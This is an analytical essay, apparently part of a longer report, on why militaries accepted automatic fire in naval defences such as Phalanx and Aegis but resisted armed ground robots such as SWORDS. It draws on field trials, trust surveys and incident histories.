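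In a second trial, Bonilla, Boisvert and colleagues (2026), in *FLINT*, sent a wheeled robot along the same forest and gravel route four times in one day, changing only the software that judged which ground it could cross. On each run of about 1.1 kilometres, the robot drove itself for 87.5% to 99% of the way, and the operator intervened three to eight times. The robot averaged roughly 0.6 metres per second, well below walking pace. Bonilla and colleagues also explain that experience with one robot transfers poorly to another because robots differ in what they can cross. Software trained on a heavy vehicle that can crush bushes treats them as passable, and a smaller robot using that software gets stuck.

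*PIVOT* (2026) provides the best evidence that the surroundings matter. Researchers drove a robot five times over a course with four kinds of ground to compare older software, which judges terrain by its shape, with a new system that also uses a vision-language model to identify the terrain.

| Ground | Distance driven without human help, older software | Distance driven without human help, new software | Human interventions, older and new |
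|---|---|---|---|
| Parking lot | 100% | 100% | 0 and 0 |
| Around a building | 85.2% | 96.3% | 3 and 1 |
| Woods | 22.7% | 92.6% | 5 and 2 |
| Grass | 12.3% | 100% | 3 and 0 |

The older software was perfect in the parking lot and nearly useless in grass, probably because tall grass is shaped much like a solid obstacle. The new system closed most of the gap but needed about 20 extra minutes. Difficult ground is therefore partly a software problem, and the software is improving fast.

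Ground autonomy has not improved enough for the operator to stop watching, because nobody knows in advance where the next problem will come. Even the best runs by the teams of Sivaprakasam and Bonilla needed help about every 375 to 750 metres, with no enemy trying to stop the robots. In *When to Ask for Help* (2026), a small vehicle relying on its own sensors needed ten manual interventions on a hilly 563-metre route with shrubs and tall grass. The researchers' remedy was to have a drone inspect the doubtful patches from above.

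### Radio links and breakdowns

Operators usually control ground robots through an antenna that needs a clear line of sight. Hinton gives a maximum control range of 1,500 metres for the THeMIS, a tracked robot about the size of a small car that several European countries have bought.

Antenna height explains much of why drones are easier to control by radio than ground robots. A standard approximation puts the longest line of sight for radio, in kilometres, at 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. Two antennas two metres above flat ground can reach each other at about 12 kilometres. If one of them is on a drone at 5,000 metres, the distance is almost 300 kilometres, and a satellite link removes that limit. On real ground, a wood, a ridge or a row of houses can cut off a robot long before it gets 12 kilometres away. Jamming further shortens the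 range of drones and ground robots, as both sides have found in Ukraine.

RACER vehicles can drive themselves without GPS or a map prepared in advance, so in principle they can keep moving after losing contact. But an armed robot that needs a human order to fire cannot shoot until the link comes back. The only way around this is to let the machine choose its own targets, which is the hardest thing to get right on the ground.

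Breakdowns are the other practical limit, and the best-known figures are more than twenty years old. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) pooled ten studies of 15 models that rescue teams or soldiers had used. One study came from the search of the World Trade Center ruins, another followed 13 robots in regular use for two years, and the rest were field tests. *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (Carlson, Murphy and Nelson, 2004) put the average time between failures at 6 to 20 hours.

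The range is wide partly because researchers disagreed about what counts as a failure. Carlson (2004) sorted 44 examples from 13 studies in a master's thesis, *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*. The most common physical faults were in the control system and in the parts that move the robot or handle objects. Short radio range in cities and too little bandwidth were also common problems. In two of the studies, people could repair two-thirds of the failures on the spot. But in another, 94% of the failures stopped the robot's task until somebody repaired the robot.

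If failures come at random and at a constant rate, a robot that averages six hours between them has about a 51% chance of completing a four-hour patrol without one. If it averages 20 hours, the chance is about 82%. Few leaders would rely on the first robot to guard a flank, though a platoon could plan around the second.

Today's robots are probably more reliable, but they still have no crew to repair them. Hinton points out that a tank crew can refit a track that comes off, but if a robot loses one, someone has to go out and recover it. Power is also a constraint. The THeMIS runs for an hour and a half on its battery, or 15 hours with its diesel engine, which is easier for the enemy to detect because it makes more noise and heat.

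The Air Force bought the Predator even though it was unreliable for years, so unreliability alone does not keep a weapon out of service. A Predator crash usually cost the Air Force only money because the crew was elsewhere, but soldiers whose robot breaks down on patrol have to abandon it to the enemy or risk their lives fetching it.

### Fighter, civilian or comrade

In August 2009, Ramos's platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong position and wounded two Rangers.

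Ramos concludes that a human must keep the decision, and adds that software able to flag contradictions between those reports might have prevented the mistake. The story supports the second point better than the first. Experienced people with air support, radios and several sources of information still shot at their own side, so a machine does not have to be perfect to match them. The story does show how confusing close combat can be, even for the people best prepared for it.

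Ramos's argument against machines rests on examples such as a child crouching by a road, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. A camera would record much the same image in each case. More training data may not help much if the difference is what the child intends.

Recognition software does much better with vehicles. Hinton cites one study in which software detected them 97.25% to 99.5% of the time at distances of 2,000 to 5,000 metres, by day and by night, and another with accuracy above 85%. But a commander cannot work out from the detection rate alone how many alarms will be false, because that also depends on how many harmless things are in view.

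In an example with invented numbers, a detector catches 99% of hostile objects and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. In a street, it scans 500 people, five of them fighters. Over a warship, it scans nine missiles and one airliner.

| | Street | Sky |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile objects | 5 | 9 |
| Harmless objects | 495 | 1 |
| Correct alarms, on average | 4.95 | 8.91 |
| False alarms, on average | 4.95 | 0.01 |
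| Share of alarms that are false | 50% | About 0.1% |

The same detector's alarms are correct about half the time in the street and almost always in the sky. To get 95% of the street alarms right, engineers would have to reduce the share of civilians it wrongly flags from one in 100 to about one in 1,900. Detecting more of the fighters would hardly help, since it already detects nearly all of them.

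The example understates the difficulty on the ground because it gives the detector the same error rate in both places, although a missile's speed and course make it far easier to tell from an airliner than a rifle is from a broom. It also understates the danger in the air because it counts false alarms rather than deaths. If the airliner carries 200 people and the weapon fires at every alarm, it kills an average of two innocent people in the sky and about five in the street, a much smaller gap than the one between the false-alarm rates.

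The sky is also simple only some of the time. Over a busy airport in peacetime there may be hundreds of airliners and no missiles, so every alarm would be false. A commander can wait to switch on an air defence weapon until an attack is likely, when hostile objects make up much of what it detects. A platoon leader in a town rarely gets such a moment, because civilians are there throughout the fight.

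Having a human check each alarm before the weapon fires reduces the danger but demands attention. Half the alarms in the street are false, and the operator has to examine each one while the fight goes on. Enemies can also try to fool the software. Hinton describes a 3D-printed turtle that researchers designed to make a computer mistake it for a rifle, although he doubts that such tricks would often work against several sensors at once outside a laboratory.

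### What troops and officers trust

The troops best placed to judge armed drones may be those who call in air strikes close to their own positions. Schneider and Macdonald, whose book on crewless weapons gives most weight to service identity, surveyed about 450 of these troops from all the American services in 2014 and early 2015. The respondents were joint terminal attack controllers, who direct aircraft from the ground, and joint fires observers, who help them. In a *Foreign Affairs* article on the results, quoted in War on the Rocks, Schneider and Macdonald wrote that troops "see drones as riskier and less trustworthy than manned aircraft". Respondents preferred crewed aircraft most strongly when troops on the ground were under fire.

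Humans flew the remotely piloted aircraft in the survey and chose every target, so people can distrust a crewless weapon even when no machine judgement is involved. Some respondents wanted pilots who shared the danger.

*Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (Macdonald and Schneider, 2018) distinguishes confidence, the belief that a drone can do a mission, from trust, the willingness to use it for one. People can have one without the other, so better machines might not be enough to win the trust of those who rely on them.

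Critics thought the respondents did not know drones well. War on the Rocks published a reply that questioned how many of them had ever called in a drone strike. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2018) attributed part of the distrust to an engineering problem. A drone crew sees the ground as if through a soda straw, without a cockpit pilot's wider view, and that can lead to attacks on friendly troops.

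Macdonald and Schneider used their survey data to test whether experience with drones was linked to support for them. On average, drones made up only 20% of the aircraft respondents had controlled. Those who had used drones more were slightly more favourable, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.31). Respondents who had more contact than average with drone crews, in person or by phone, were about twice as likely to prefer drones and about twice as likely to have no preference, but this result was not statistically significant either (p = 0.11). Experience may increase support, but the survey cannot show that it does. The survey also used a snowball sample, in which participants recruit others, and it measured attitudes more than ten years ago.

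Armed drones spread widely even though many of the troops they supported preferred crewed aircraft. Those troops did not decide what the Air Force bought. Low trust among ground troops may therefore matter more for a robot that has to move with the platoon, since soldiers who do not trust it can leave it behind.

Senior officers have also worried about control in the air. Breaking Defense reported that at a conference during the Obama years, an Army colonel in charge of lethal drone requirements promised, "We will always have a man in the loop." At the same event, the technical director of the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory said military leaders worried most about whether they could rein in a heavily armed drone if its systems failed. A retired Army aviation chief offered another reason, that both services wanted to protect their troop numbers. An officer with that motive could easily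 present it as concern about control, so stated worries are weak evidence of why a weapon is held back.

A later survey directly measured officers' trust in machines that choose targets. In the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College describes an October 2023 experiment with officers at the Army and Navy war colleges, where the services send likely future generals and admirals. Each officer read nine scenarios about a new AI-enabled technology in a war against a major power and rated their trust in it from one to five. Lushenko randomly varied the technology's features, such as whether it was lethal, how often it misidentified targets and whether humans supervised it.

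Nearly 100 of them gave usable answers. Their trust fell sharply when the technology carried out lethal strikes by itself. It rose with human supervision, accurate identification, fewer civilian deaths and compliance with international law. One officer wanted accuracy above 95% before trusting a strike system with no human to hold accountable. The detector in the street example would seem to pass that test because it classifies 99% of people correctly, yet half its alarms are false. An officer who saw only the 99% figure could trust it far too much.

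Nearly 500 officer cadets took the same survey a month later. They were more trusting than the senior officers and more willing to accept misidentified targets if the weapon contributed most to the mission. Trust may grow as they are promoted or shrink with experience. Neither group was a representative sample, but the experiment varied the features at random, so it supports the idea that control affects trust.

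### The objection from remote control

Remote control ought to remove most of these difficulties, because a human operator, rather than software, judges the terrain and distinguishes combatants from civilians. If controllability explains the resistance, a robot under close human control should have been welcome. SWORDS was such a robot, but the Army never used it to fire at an enemy.

Remote control solves the problem of judgement but relies even more on the radio link. It also ties up soldiers, and Hinton reports that in some experiments it took three to manage one ground robot adequately. At Project Convergence 22, a large American exercise, an officer described junior soldiers being quickly overwhelmed as they tried to run crewless systems from a tablet in the back of a moving armoured vehicle. Motion sickness can make the task harder.

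Drones also need many people, but their crews usually work far from the fight, so the infantry unit they support doesn't have to give up any soldiers to operate them. The operator of a robot with a 1,500-metre radio link is usually one of the unit's own soldiers, who looks at a screen within range of enemy weapons while another soldier keeps watch. A remotely controlled gun may therefore leave a small unit with fewer people fighting.

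This explanation works less well for the robots and guns that armies did accept. Bomb disposal robots have been in service for decades despite having the same short links and the same tendency to break down. Their work is slow and deliberate, though, and the operator can usually stay nearby while the team waits for a second attempt. Armies also fit many crewed vehicles with guns that a soldier aims by camera from inside the armour. That soldier also relies on a screen, but a cable replaces the radio, and a crew is there to drive and make repairs. Armies were evidently willing to fire by remote control on the ground as long as a crew accompanied the gun.

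Poor control gives armies a good reason to keep remotely operated robots out of moving firefights, but it does not explain why they made so little use of them in fixed positions, where the operator could choose the ground in advance, test the link and recover the robot afterwards. Hinton himself thought armed robots could work there. For example, three robots could cover an attack from a flank, with a human authorising each engagement, or robots could guard a line against tanks.

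RUSI's *Uncrewed Ground Systems* recommends keeping robots in rear areas or in roles at a distance from the enemy. It also recommends that units request the larger robots as they request aircraft, so that platoons do not have to look after them. It warns that managing the robots may take more soldiers than before. An army that had hoped robots would reduce the number of soldiers it needed would then have little reason to buy them.

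## Why navies let guns and missiles fire without an order for each shot

On 21 October 1967 small Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat off Port Said with Soviet Styx missiles. Until then navies had designed their air defences to stop crewed aircraft. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval guns, navies panicked because even a small country could now sink a large warship.

The US Navy was already working on defending ships against missiles when the Eilat was lost, and the loss made that work urgent. Fandom's wiki article *Aegis Combat System* dates the engineering programme that became Aegis to 1964, and according to NavWeaps the Navy first tested a short-range defensive version of its Sparrow missile at sea in February 1967. Rear Admiral Tom Druggan, speaking in *Maritime Security Dialogue*, a series run by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces Aegis to failures in live-fire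 tests during the 1960s and to the prospect of many cruise missiles attacking a group of ships almost at once.

To build a last line of defence for ships, General Dynamics started with the Vulcan, a six-barrelled gun that the Army mounted on armoured vehicles and a soldier aimed. Its engineers built an automatic version for ships, which became Phalanx, and a prototype went aboard USS King in 1973. The Navy then put a second prototype on an old destroyer and fired several kinds of missile at the ship, and the gun shot them all down. In trials on USS Bigelow in 1977, it picked out small missile-like targets against nearby islands despite heavy jamming. The Federation of American Scientists' *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)* lists the first orders in 1978, for 23 American and 14 foreign systems. Phalanx went to sea on an aircraft carrier in 1980, and the first Aegis ship followed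 in 1983. The US Navy bought both systems in peacetime, because of its own tests and another navy's loss.

### The time budget

A missile that skims the waves stays below a ship's horizon until late in its flight. A radar 15 metres above the water can first detect a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 4.12 × (√15 + √5) = 25 kilometres away, using the same approximation that gives the range of a robot's radio link.

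Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, puts the speed of cruise missiles such as the Houthis' Al Mandeb 2 at around 1,100 kilometres per hour, or roughly 300 metres per second. A fast supersonic missile might fly at 850 metres per second. The table sets both speeds against the distances at which an early Phalanx carries out each step of an engagement, according to NavWeaps.

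| Missile's distance | Event | Time left at 300 m/s | Time left at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km | Missile comes over the horizon | 84 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 18.5 km | Phalanx's search radar picks it up | 62 seconds | 22 seconds |
| 9.3 km | Tracking radar locks on | 31 seconds | 11 seconds |
| 3.7 km | Gun opens fire | 12 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 1.5 km | Missile enters the gun's effective range | 5 seconds | 2 seconds |

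These figures are for one ship alone. An aircraft overhead can see much further and warn the crew earlier, and a missile that flies high comes into view sooner. The time available also has to include the flight of whatever the ship fires back. But the incoming weapon's speed matters more than any of this. A propeller-driven attack drone at 50 metres per second would need more than eight minutes to cover the same 25 kilometres, and a crew could deal with one such drone entirely by hand.

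### How Phalanx works

Sailors load the gun, switch it on and choose a mode. In automatic mode, the search radar turns 90 times a minute, so it sweeps each direction every two-thirds of a second. When it finds something, the software applies a few simple tests:

- Is the object coming closer? The software discards anything moving away.
- Could it turn and hit the ship, given its present course and speed?
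- Does its speed fall between a minimum and a maximum? The operator can adjust both limits.

The software ranks whatever passes and can handle up to six threats at a time. By design, it does not check for the coded radio signal that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves, though other naval systems do. A Navy training text, *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, describes a Ship Self-Defense System that combines those signals with radar tracks and can either recommend a shot or, in automatic mode, fire.

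Next the tracking radar locks on to the most urgent threat, and the gun opens fire at about 3.7 kilometres. The radar tracks both the missile and the outgoing shells, and the computer adjusts the gun's aim until they meet. According to NavWeaps, the third shell is usually on target. The shells carry no explosive. They either set off the missile's warhead or damage its body so badly that the rush of air breaks it up. When the target disappears from the radar, or suddenly changes course and speed as it breaks up, the gun turns to the next threat or ceases fire.

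Later models of Phalanx fire 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, enough for about 21 seconds of fire. Shooting continuously at a single slow missile from 3.7 kilometres away until it arrived could use more than half the magazine. Phalanx is therefore poorly suited to stopping the mass attack that worried Druggan's predecessors.

In manual mode the computer does everything up to the recommendation to fire, and an operator presses the button. In automatic mode an operator can override the gun, but has only 4 to 12 seconds once firing begins and cannot stop shells already in the air. An override would probably save a friendly aircraft only if the operator already knew it was friendly from another source, such as a radio call.

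These tests do not detect whether people are on board. The U.S. Navy lists both missiles and high-speed aircraft as threats that Phalanx engages automatically, and a fighter diving towards the ship would pass the same three tests as a missile. The current version also has a thermal camera for use against small boats, helicopters and drones.

### Aegis and the captain's rules

Aegis is the computer system that connects a warship's main radar to its missiles and other weapons. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes it as a "total weapon system, from detection to kill", with a radar that can follow more than 100 targets. In *Army of None*, Scharre (2018) describes visiting the school in Dahlgren, Virginia, where the Navy trains Aegis crews. The school's commander, Captain Pete Galluch, had sailors fire simulated missiles in each of the system's settings.

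| Setting | What the computer does | What a human does | Time to fire in the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Shows the target | Works out the shot and fires | Well under a minute |
| Semi-Auto | Works out part of the shot | Makes the final decision | Less than half the manual time |
| Auto SM | Works out more of the shot | Must still act before it fires | Not given |
| Auto-Special | Fires at anything that meets its rules | Watches and can stop it | A few heartbeats |

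If a manual shot takes 45 seconds, the crew can fire while the 300-metre-per-second missile is still 12 kilometres away, but the supersonic missile would hit the ship 15 seconds before the crew could fire. Semi-Auto, at perhaps 20 seconds, would launch with the supersonic missile 8 kilometres away, which is tight but possible. Galluch's sailors also knew that a target was coming, so a crew surprised at three in the morning would be slower.

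Galluch thought manual control worked well against one or two threats. He worried about a ship that is directing fighters, launching a helicopter and exchanging fire with patrol boats when several cruise missiles arrive from different angles. The watch is only ten or twelve people. "You want the man in the loop as much as possible," he said, but a crew can get overwhelmed.

The rules behind the settings, which the Navy calls doctrine statements, matter more than the settings themselves. Months before a ship sails, a board of its officers and senior enlisted sailors drafts these statements using intelligence about threats in the region. One statement might require a human to approve every shot at an aircraft, while another might let the computer fire at cruise missiles without approval. The captain approves the set and can later activate statements within seconds, one at a time or as a package.

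When the ship reaches its station, the crew tests the rules against real traffic to see whether anything there would trigger them. The test is safe because of a key called the Fire Inhibit Switch. Unless someone turns the key to green, no voltage reaches the weapons and nothing can launch, regardless of the computer's output.

Only the captain, or the officer on watch with the captain's written authorization, may activate the rules. Captains rarely do so. Galluch told Scharre he had spent months at a time in the Gulf with no rules active, although he kept them tested and ready. In the Auto-Special demonstration, the officer on watch held the key throughout and turned it back to red as soon as the missile launched. In a final run, Galluch let the computer fire and then ordered his sailors to abort. They pressed a button, and the simulated missile destroyed itself in flight.

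Aegis crews have the kind of control that the controllability explanation calls for, and they spend months preparing to use it. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from ARI, an American group that campaigns on AI policy, argues that design choices made before a weapon enters service largely determine how well people can oversee it. This describes Phalanx fairly well, since its operators can change only the mode and a few limits. It fits Aegis less well, because each ship's officers change much of the system's behaviour for each deployment. But they can do that only because engineers designed the system to accept new rules and the Navy pays for the training.

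### Recent fighting at sea

Warships have been shooting down Houthi missiles and drones in the Red Sea and the Gulf of Aden since late 2023, mostly with missiles fired at long range. The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* quotes a CNN report that American destroyers had stopped earlier Houthi missiles at eight miles or more. A missile flying at 300 metres per second takes about 45 seconds to cover eight miles, so crews could have ordered those shots one by one.

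On 30 January 2024 a cruise missile came within a nautical mile of the destroyer USS Gravely, about six seconds from impact, before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down. It was the first time an American ship had used the Phalanx in that campaign. The Maritime Executive reports that the British destroyer HMS Diamond had also needed its guns three weeks earlier, on a day when it shot down seven drones.

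The Gravely's gun may well have been in automatic mode, because a person would have had very little time to react at those distances. But an operator already watching the screen in manual mode could still have fired it in time. CENTCOM (2024), the American command for the Middle East, announced the shootdown without naming the weapon or its mode. A defence official confirmed to Military Times (2024) that it was Phalanx, but would not say why the ship relied on it when it also carries missiles with a much longer range.

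During the 2026 war with Iran, USS Spruance destroyed a dozen drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles, according to *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (Bahtic, 2026). USS Frank E. Petersen Jr. warded off scores of Iranian missiles and drones, according to *After 40 days of combat, Navy destroyer returns home* (Hlad, 2026). Neither count shows how many of the shots a human ordered. Navies are secretive about such details, and at Dahlgren Scharre was not allowed to write down the exact commands. Ship defence clearly works in combat, but the evidence that automatic modes do much of the firing is thinner than the usual accounts suggest.

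### Three claims on the same case

The simplest explanation is military need. A crew working entirely by hand is too slow to save its ship from a supersonic missile. Galluch's conduct supports this explanation, since he kept the automatic rules off for months and would have turned them on for a fight too fast for his sailors. Captains who delegated firing because they liked the technology would presumably leave it on.

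The Army's behaviour supports this too. In 2005 it sent a land version of Phalanx to Iraq to protect bases from rockets and mortar shells, and by 2008 it had more than 30 there and nearby. The Army had not let SWORDS fire a shot, but it bought the Navy's gun once it faced a threat with seconds of warning. The purchase does not prove that soldiers ran the gun in automatic, but it shows that the resistance to armed machines was selective.

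Automatic fire is arguably controllable at sea because simple rules are good enough there. Almost anything that flies low and fast towards a warship on the open ocean is a missile, so the Phalanx gun can rely on tests of course and speed.

However, warships often work close to shore, among airliners, helicopters and fishing boats. Air defence crews shot down airliners in 1988, 2014 and 2020, and *Meaning-less Human Control*, a critical study of automated air defence, has a case study of each. Even on open water, where ships are easy to find, navies have mostly kept humans in charge of choosing which ones to sink. In an interview with the U.S. Army, Scharre objected to treating Aegis as a precedent for robots that hunt by themselves. He said the equivalent would be to set an Aegis ship to Auto-Special, point it at enemy territory and have everybody get off.

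Automatic fire also fits the Navy's identity as a service. A captain already fights from a room full of screens, through a combat system that other people operate, so letting it fire by itself is a smaller step than it would be for an infantry sergeant. The system also protects the ship, which Builder thought the Navy valued above almost everything, and no sailor's career depends on aiming the gun by hand. Captains are used to acting alone, so writing the system's rules in advance is a natural extension of their authority. A slide from a Navy officer course, FAS's *FIGHTING DOCTRINE (Notebook)*, tells them to "take the tactical initiative, and inform superiors of the results".

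But the Army, which has no ship's captains, also accepted automatic modes on Patriot. According to Scharre, Patriot crews in 2003 chose between a few modes that designers had written years earlier, while Aegis carried out the captain's own intentions. Service identity may explain who writes the rules and how closely people watch the machine, but it explains much less about why either service wanted the machine to fire.

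### Ships that kept the automatic mode off

The explanations make different predictions when a missile could arrive at any moment but friendly or civilian aircraft fill the sky. The need explanation predicts that a captain will switch to automatic mode, while the controllability explanation predicts that the captain will keep it off. The identity explanation leaves the choice to the captain and does not predict which one the captain will make.

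On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two Exocet missiles in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx gun never fired. In the Los Angeles Times article *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, the captain, Glenn Brindel, said he normally kept the gun in manual because in automatic it might shoot at harmless low-flying aircraft, and that he could not switch it in time. Accounts of the gun's mode differ. According to NavWeaps it was in standby, and according to the U.S. Naval Institute the crew put it in standby at about 21:08, just as the Iraqi pilot was firing the second missile.

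An earlier incident helps explain Brindel's caution. He told reporters that an American warship had nearly shot down an Iranian 747 full of pilgrims in 1985, and Time reprinted his account of how the Navy drilled the incident into every captain in the Gulf. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1987) argued that he would have been derelict to use automatic mode under the rules he had been given. But the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile* quoted industry sources who questioned his reasoning, and sources who said the gun's radar should have sounded an alarm even in manual mode.

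Israel's navy had a similar loss in July 2006, when a Hezbollah missile hit the missile boat Hanit off Lebanon and killed four of its crew. The first official explanation, according to Greenberg's *Inquiry*, was that the crew had turned off the automatic interception system because Israeli aircraft were flying in the area. According to a later report, described in Ynetnews' *Ship crew didn't realize missile threat*, an officer had switched off some of the defences about an hour before the attack without telling the commander. The head of the navy thought the missile would have hit anyway.

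Both ships were near friendly aircraft, and both went without automatic defence when they needed it. They are weak evidence that concern about control can outweigh the need for speed, because neither crew expected a missile. Brindel thought the Iraqi pilot was unlikely to attack, and Israeli commanders had assessed that there was no missile threat. Since the need for speed looked small, a captain who considered nothing else might have made the same choice.

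Ships in the Red Sea after 2023 would make a better test, because their crews knew that missiles were coming and still had friendly aircraft around them. Their logs record when each captain changed modes. If captains switched to automatic on every missile warning, whatever was flying nearby, they did so out of need. If they had a human approve each shot until the sky was clear and accepted the extra seconds, control mattered more to them. Large differences between captains facing the same threat in the same waters would point to habit and training. The Navy has good reasons to keep those logs secret.

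## Armed ground robots in the US Army and Marine Corps since 2003

Since 2003 the US Army and Marine Corps have worked on at least five armed ground robots, but neither service has taken one into routine use with its infantry or tanks. In every case, a human was to decide when to fire. Officials have variously blamed distrust, immature technology and price. If distrust is the cause, commanders will leave the robots idle even after engineers have fixed the faults. If immature technology is the cause, work should resume as the technology improves. If price is the cause, the services should have bought the cheap robots and dropped only the expensive ones.

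### SWORDS goes to Iraq

SWORDS began as the Talon, a bomb disposal robot that the Massachusetts company Foster-Miller had been supplying to the military since 2000. Soldiers who relied on it in Iraq asked for an armed version. Engineers at the company and at Picatinny Arsenal, an Army weapons centre in New Jersey, built one in six months for about $2 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq*. They saved time by using cameras the Army already had and a remotely controlled gun mount already for sale.

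The robot stood about three feet high, moved at 4 miles per hour and carried a light machine gun with about 350 rounds. A soldier up to half a mile away drove it with joysticks, found a target on a video screen and pressed a button to fire. Because the mount held the gun steady, its makers expected it to shoot better than a soldier. But according to a 2008 history in the online magazine Strange Horizons, its accuracy in tests fell when movement was involved. Early reports put the price at $200,000 per robot.

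The Army meant to send 18 SWORDS robots to Iraq in the spring of 2005. Special operations units tried the robot that year but sent it back because the Army had not certified it as safe, Bob Quinn of Foster-Miller later said in *Robots Arming for Combat Duty* (Seffers). One serious problem was that weak radio signals had sometimes delayed commands by as long as eight seconds, according to *Robot Soldiers* (2007). Engineers changed the robot so that it ignored any command that did not arrive at once. They also added a three-part arming procedure and a kill switch so that, in the words of the programme manager, Michael Zecca, "we can kill the unit if it goes crazy."

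Three armed robots reached the 3rd Infantry Division in Iraq in June 2007. Soldiers used them to keep watch from behind sandbags and never sent them round a corner or into a building ahead of the infantry, where a mobile gun would have been most useful. "Why not just put it on a tripod," Quinn asked in an interview with Magnuson in *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*. Quinn said that senior Army leaders were uncomfortable with combat missions for safety reasons. Years later, in *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots*, Magnuson wrote that the order to hold the robots back came from the commander on the battlefield.

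### What moved, and when

The best-known explanation comes from Kevin Fahey, the Army's programme executive for ground combat systems. At a robotics conference in Pittsburgh in April 2008, he said that the turret had moved without a command. The gun had never fired by itself, but "everybody lost confidence in it". He blamed the Army's haste in developing the robot to meet an urgent wartime request, which meant skipping some of the usual engineering. The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* turned the story into a joke about mutiny, and other outlets reported that the Army had pulled the robots out of Iraq.

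Magnuson gave a different version in a later column. He wrote that shortly before deployment, one robot's whole chassis moved by itself at a demonstration for senior officers, and that the three robots went to Iraq "under a cloud of mistrust".

Foster-Miller called the story an urban legend. In Gizmodo's *Combat Robots Not Being Withdrawn From Iraq Says Company, Human Masters Safe*, a company spokeswoman admitted to three uncommanded movements. A loose wire caused one and a broken solder joint caused another. In the third, a motor burned out and the robot slid backwards down a hill. She said all three happened before the Army certified the robot as safe, and that engineers had since doubled the soldering and added backup circuits. Fahey himself wrote that SWORDS was still deployed.

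These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The slide down the hill was a movement of the chassis, and a bad wire or joint could have moved the gun. Everybody agrees that SWORDS moved by itself at least once, and nobody says that it fired by itself. The disagreement is about timing. If all the movements came before the Army's 2006 safety review, engineers had fixed the faults a year before the robots reached Iraq, and the officers who kept them behind sandbags were reacting to the robot's reputation. If one happened just before the robots left in 2007, the officers had a more recent reason. Magnuson does not date the demonstration. It may have preceded the deployment planned for 2005, so both versions could be true.

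Foster-Miller's claim about money is harder to believe. According to Strange Horizons, the company said the military had never planned to buy more than three robots. But the Army had announced 18 in 2004. In October 2007, StrategyPage's *Infantry* reported that the brigade commander who had the three robots wanted 20 more and that the Army had 80 on order. Magnuson found that the Army had authorised the larger purchase but that its acquisition office never asked for the money. In July 2007, soon after the robots arrived, Zecca had said, "we don't have the money. It's not a priority for the Army, yet."

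Eighty SWORDS robots at $200,000 each would have cost $16 million. The Army was then using thousands of unarmed ground robots in Iraq and Afghanistan, and it had paid for land-based Phalanx guns that each cost many times as much as a SWORDS. It could easily have afforded the robots, so price did not stop SWORDS in any ordinary sense.

The unarmed Talon is also evidence against a purely technical explanation. It had the same tracks and sort of radio as the armed version, and presumably many of the same faults, yet soldiers were fond of it. The Army tolerated faults in the unarmed robot that it found unacceptable in the armed one, because an uncommanded movement by a bomb disposal robot is a nuisance, while the same movement by a robot with a loaded machine gun could kill the soldiers beside it.

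Lieutenant Colonel Matt England, who wrote the infantry's requirements for robots at Fort Benning, opposed sending SWORDS into combat. He had doubted robots until he saw them search caves in Afghanistan in 2002, and then spent years trying to get more of them to infantry units. In AFCEA's *Armed Ground Robots Prepare for Action*, England cites SWORDS's mechanical reliability and the lack of useful training as his reasons. "Nobody had the remotest idea of how to employ a ground robot," he said. Quinn described this as a chicken-and-egg problem, because the Army could not work out tactics until it had enough robots to train with and did not want to buy more until it had the tactics. A few million dollars for a training unit might have solved the problem, but nobody with a budget cared enough to spend it.

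### The case against a robot that works

Some officers would have objected even if SWORDS had worked perfectly. In *Pandora's Box*, a paper for the Naval War College, Army lieutenant colonel Lisa Shay (2010) advised the commanders responsible for Iraq and Afghanistan not to use armed ground robots there at all, citing the law of war, counterinsurgency doctrine and military ethics. The paper concerns robots that a soldier aims and fires.

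The legal argument is about what the operator can perceive. A robot's camera has a narrower and coarser view than a human eye, and the operator loses the other senses. In a town, concrete and steel block radio signals, so the operator has to stay within a few dozen yards of the robot while also watching for danger to themselves. Shay expects such an operator to mistake civilians for fighters more often than a soldier on the spot would.

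The doctrinal argument is that counterinsurgency depends on winning people's trust, and that driving an armed machine into a home signals that the Americans would rather endanger the people living there than one of their own soldiers. Shay's related ethical argument is that soldiers have the right to inflict harm partly because they accept that they may be harmed themselves, so using a robot only to avoid danger undermines that justification. The paper also cites a 2006 Army survey in Iraq, in which only 55% of soldiers and 40% of Marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing a non-combatant. Shay thought it unwise to give people with those attitudes a weapon that distanced them further from its effects.

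Commanders used the Predator constantly despite the same drawbacks because, Shay argues, it could reach people whom no American soldier could reach, in remote mountains or in countries where the United States had no troops. A ground robot's operator is already near the target, and the robot makes more noise than a soldier would. Moving the operator to the United States does not work either, because a satellite link adds about half a second between the robot's camera recording something and the robot responding to a command. At a slow walking pace of three feet per second, the robot travels 18 inches in that time, which in a tunnel is enough to hit a bomb. The same delay is tolerable for a drone high above Pakistan.

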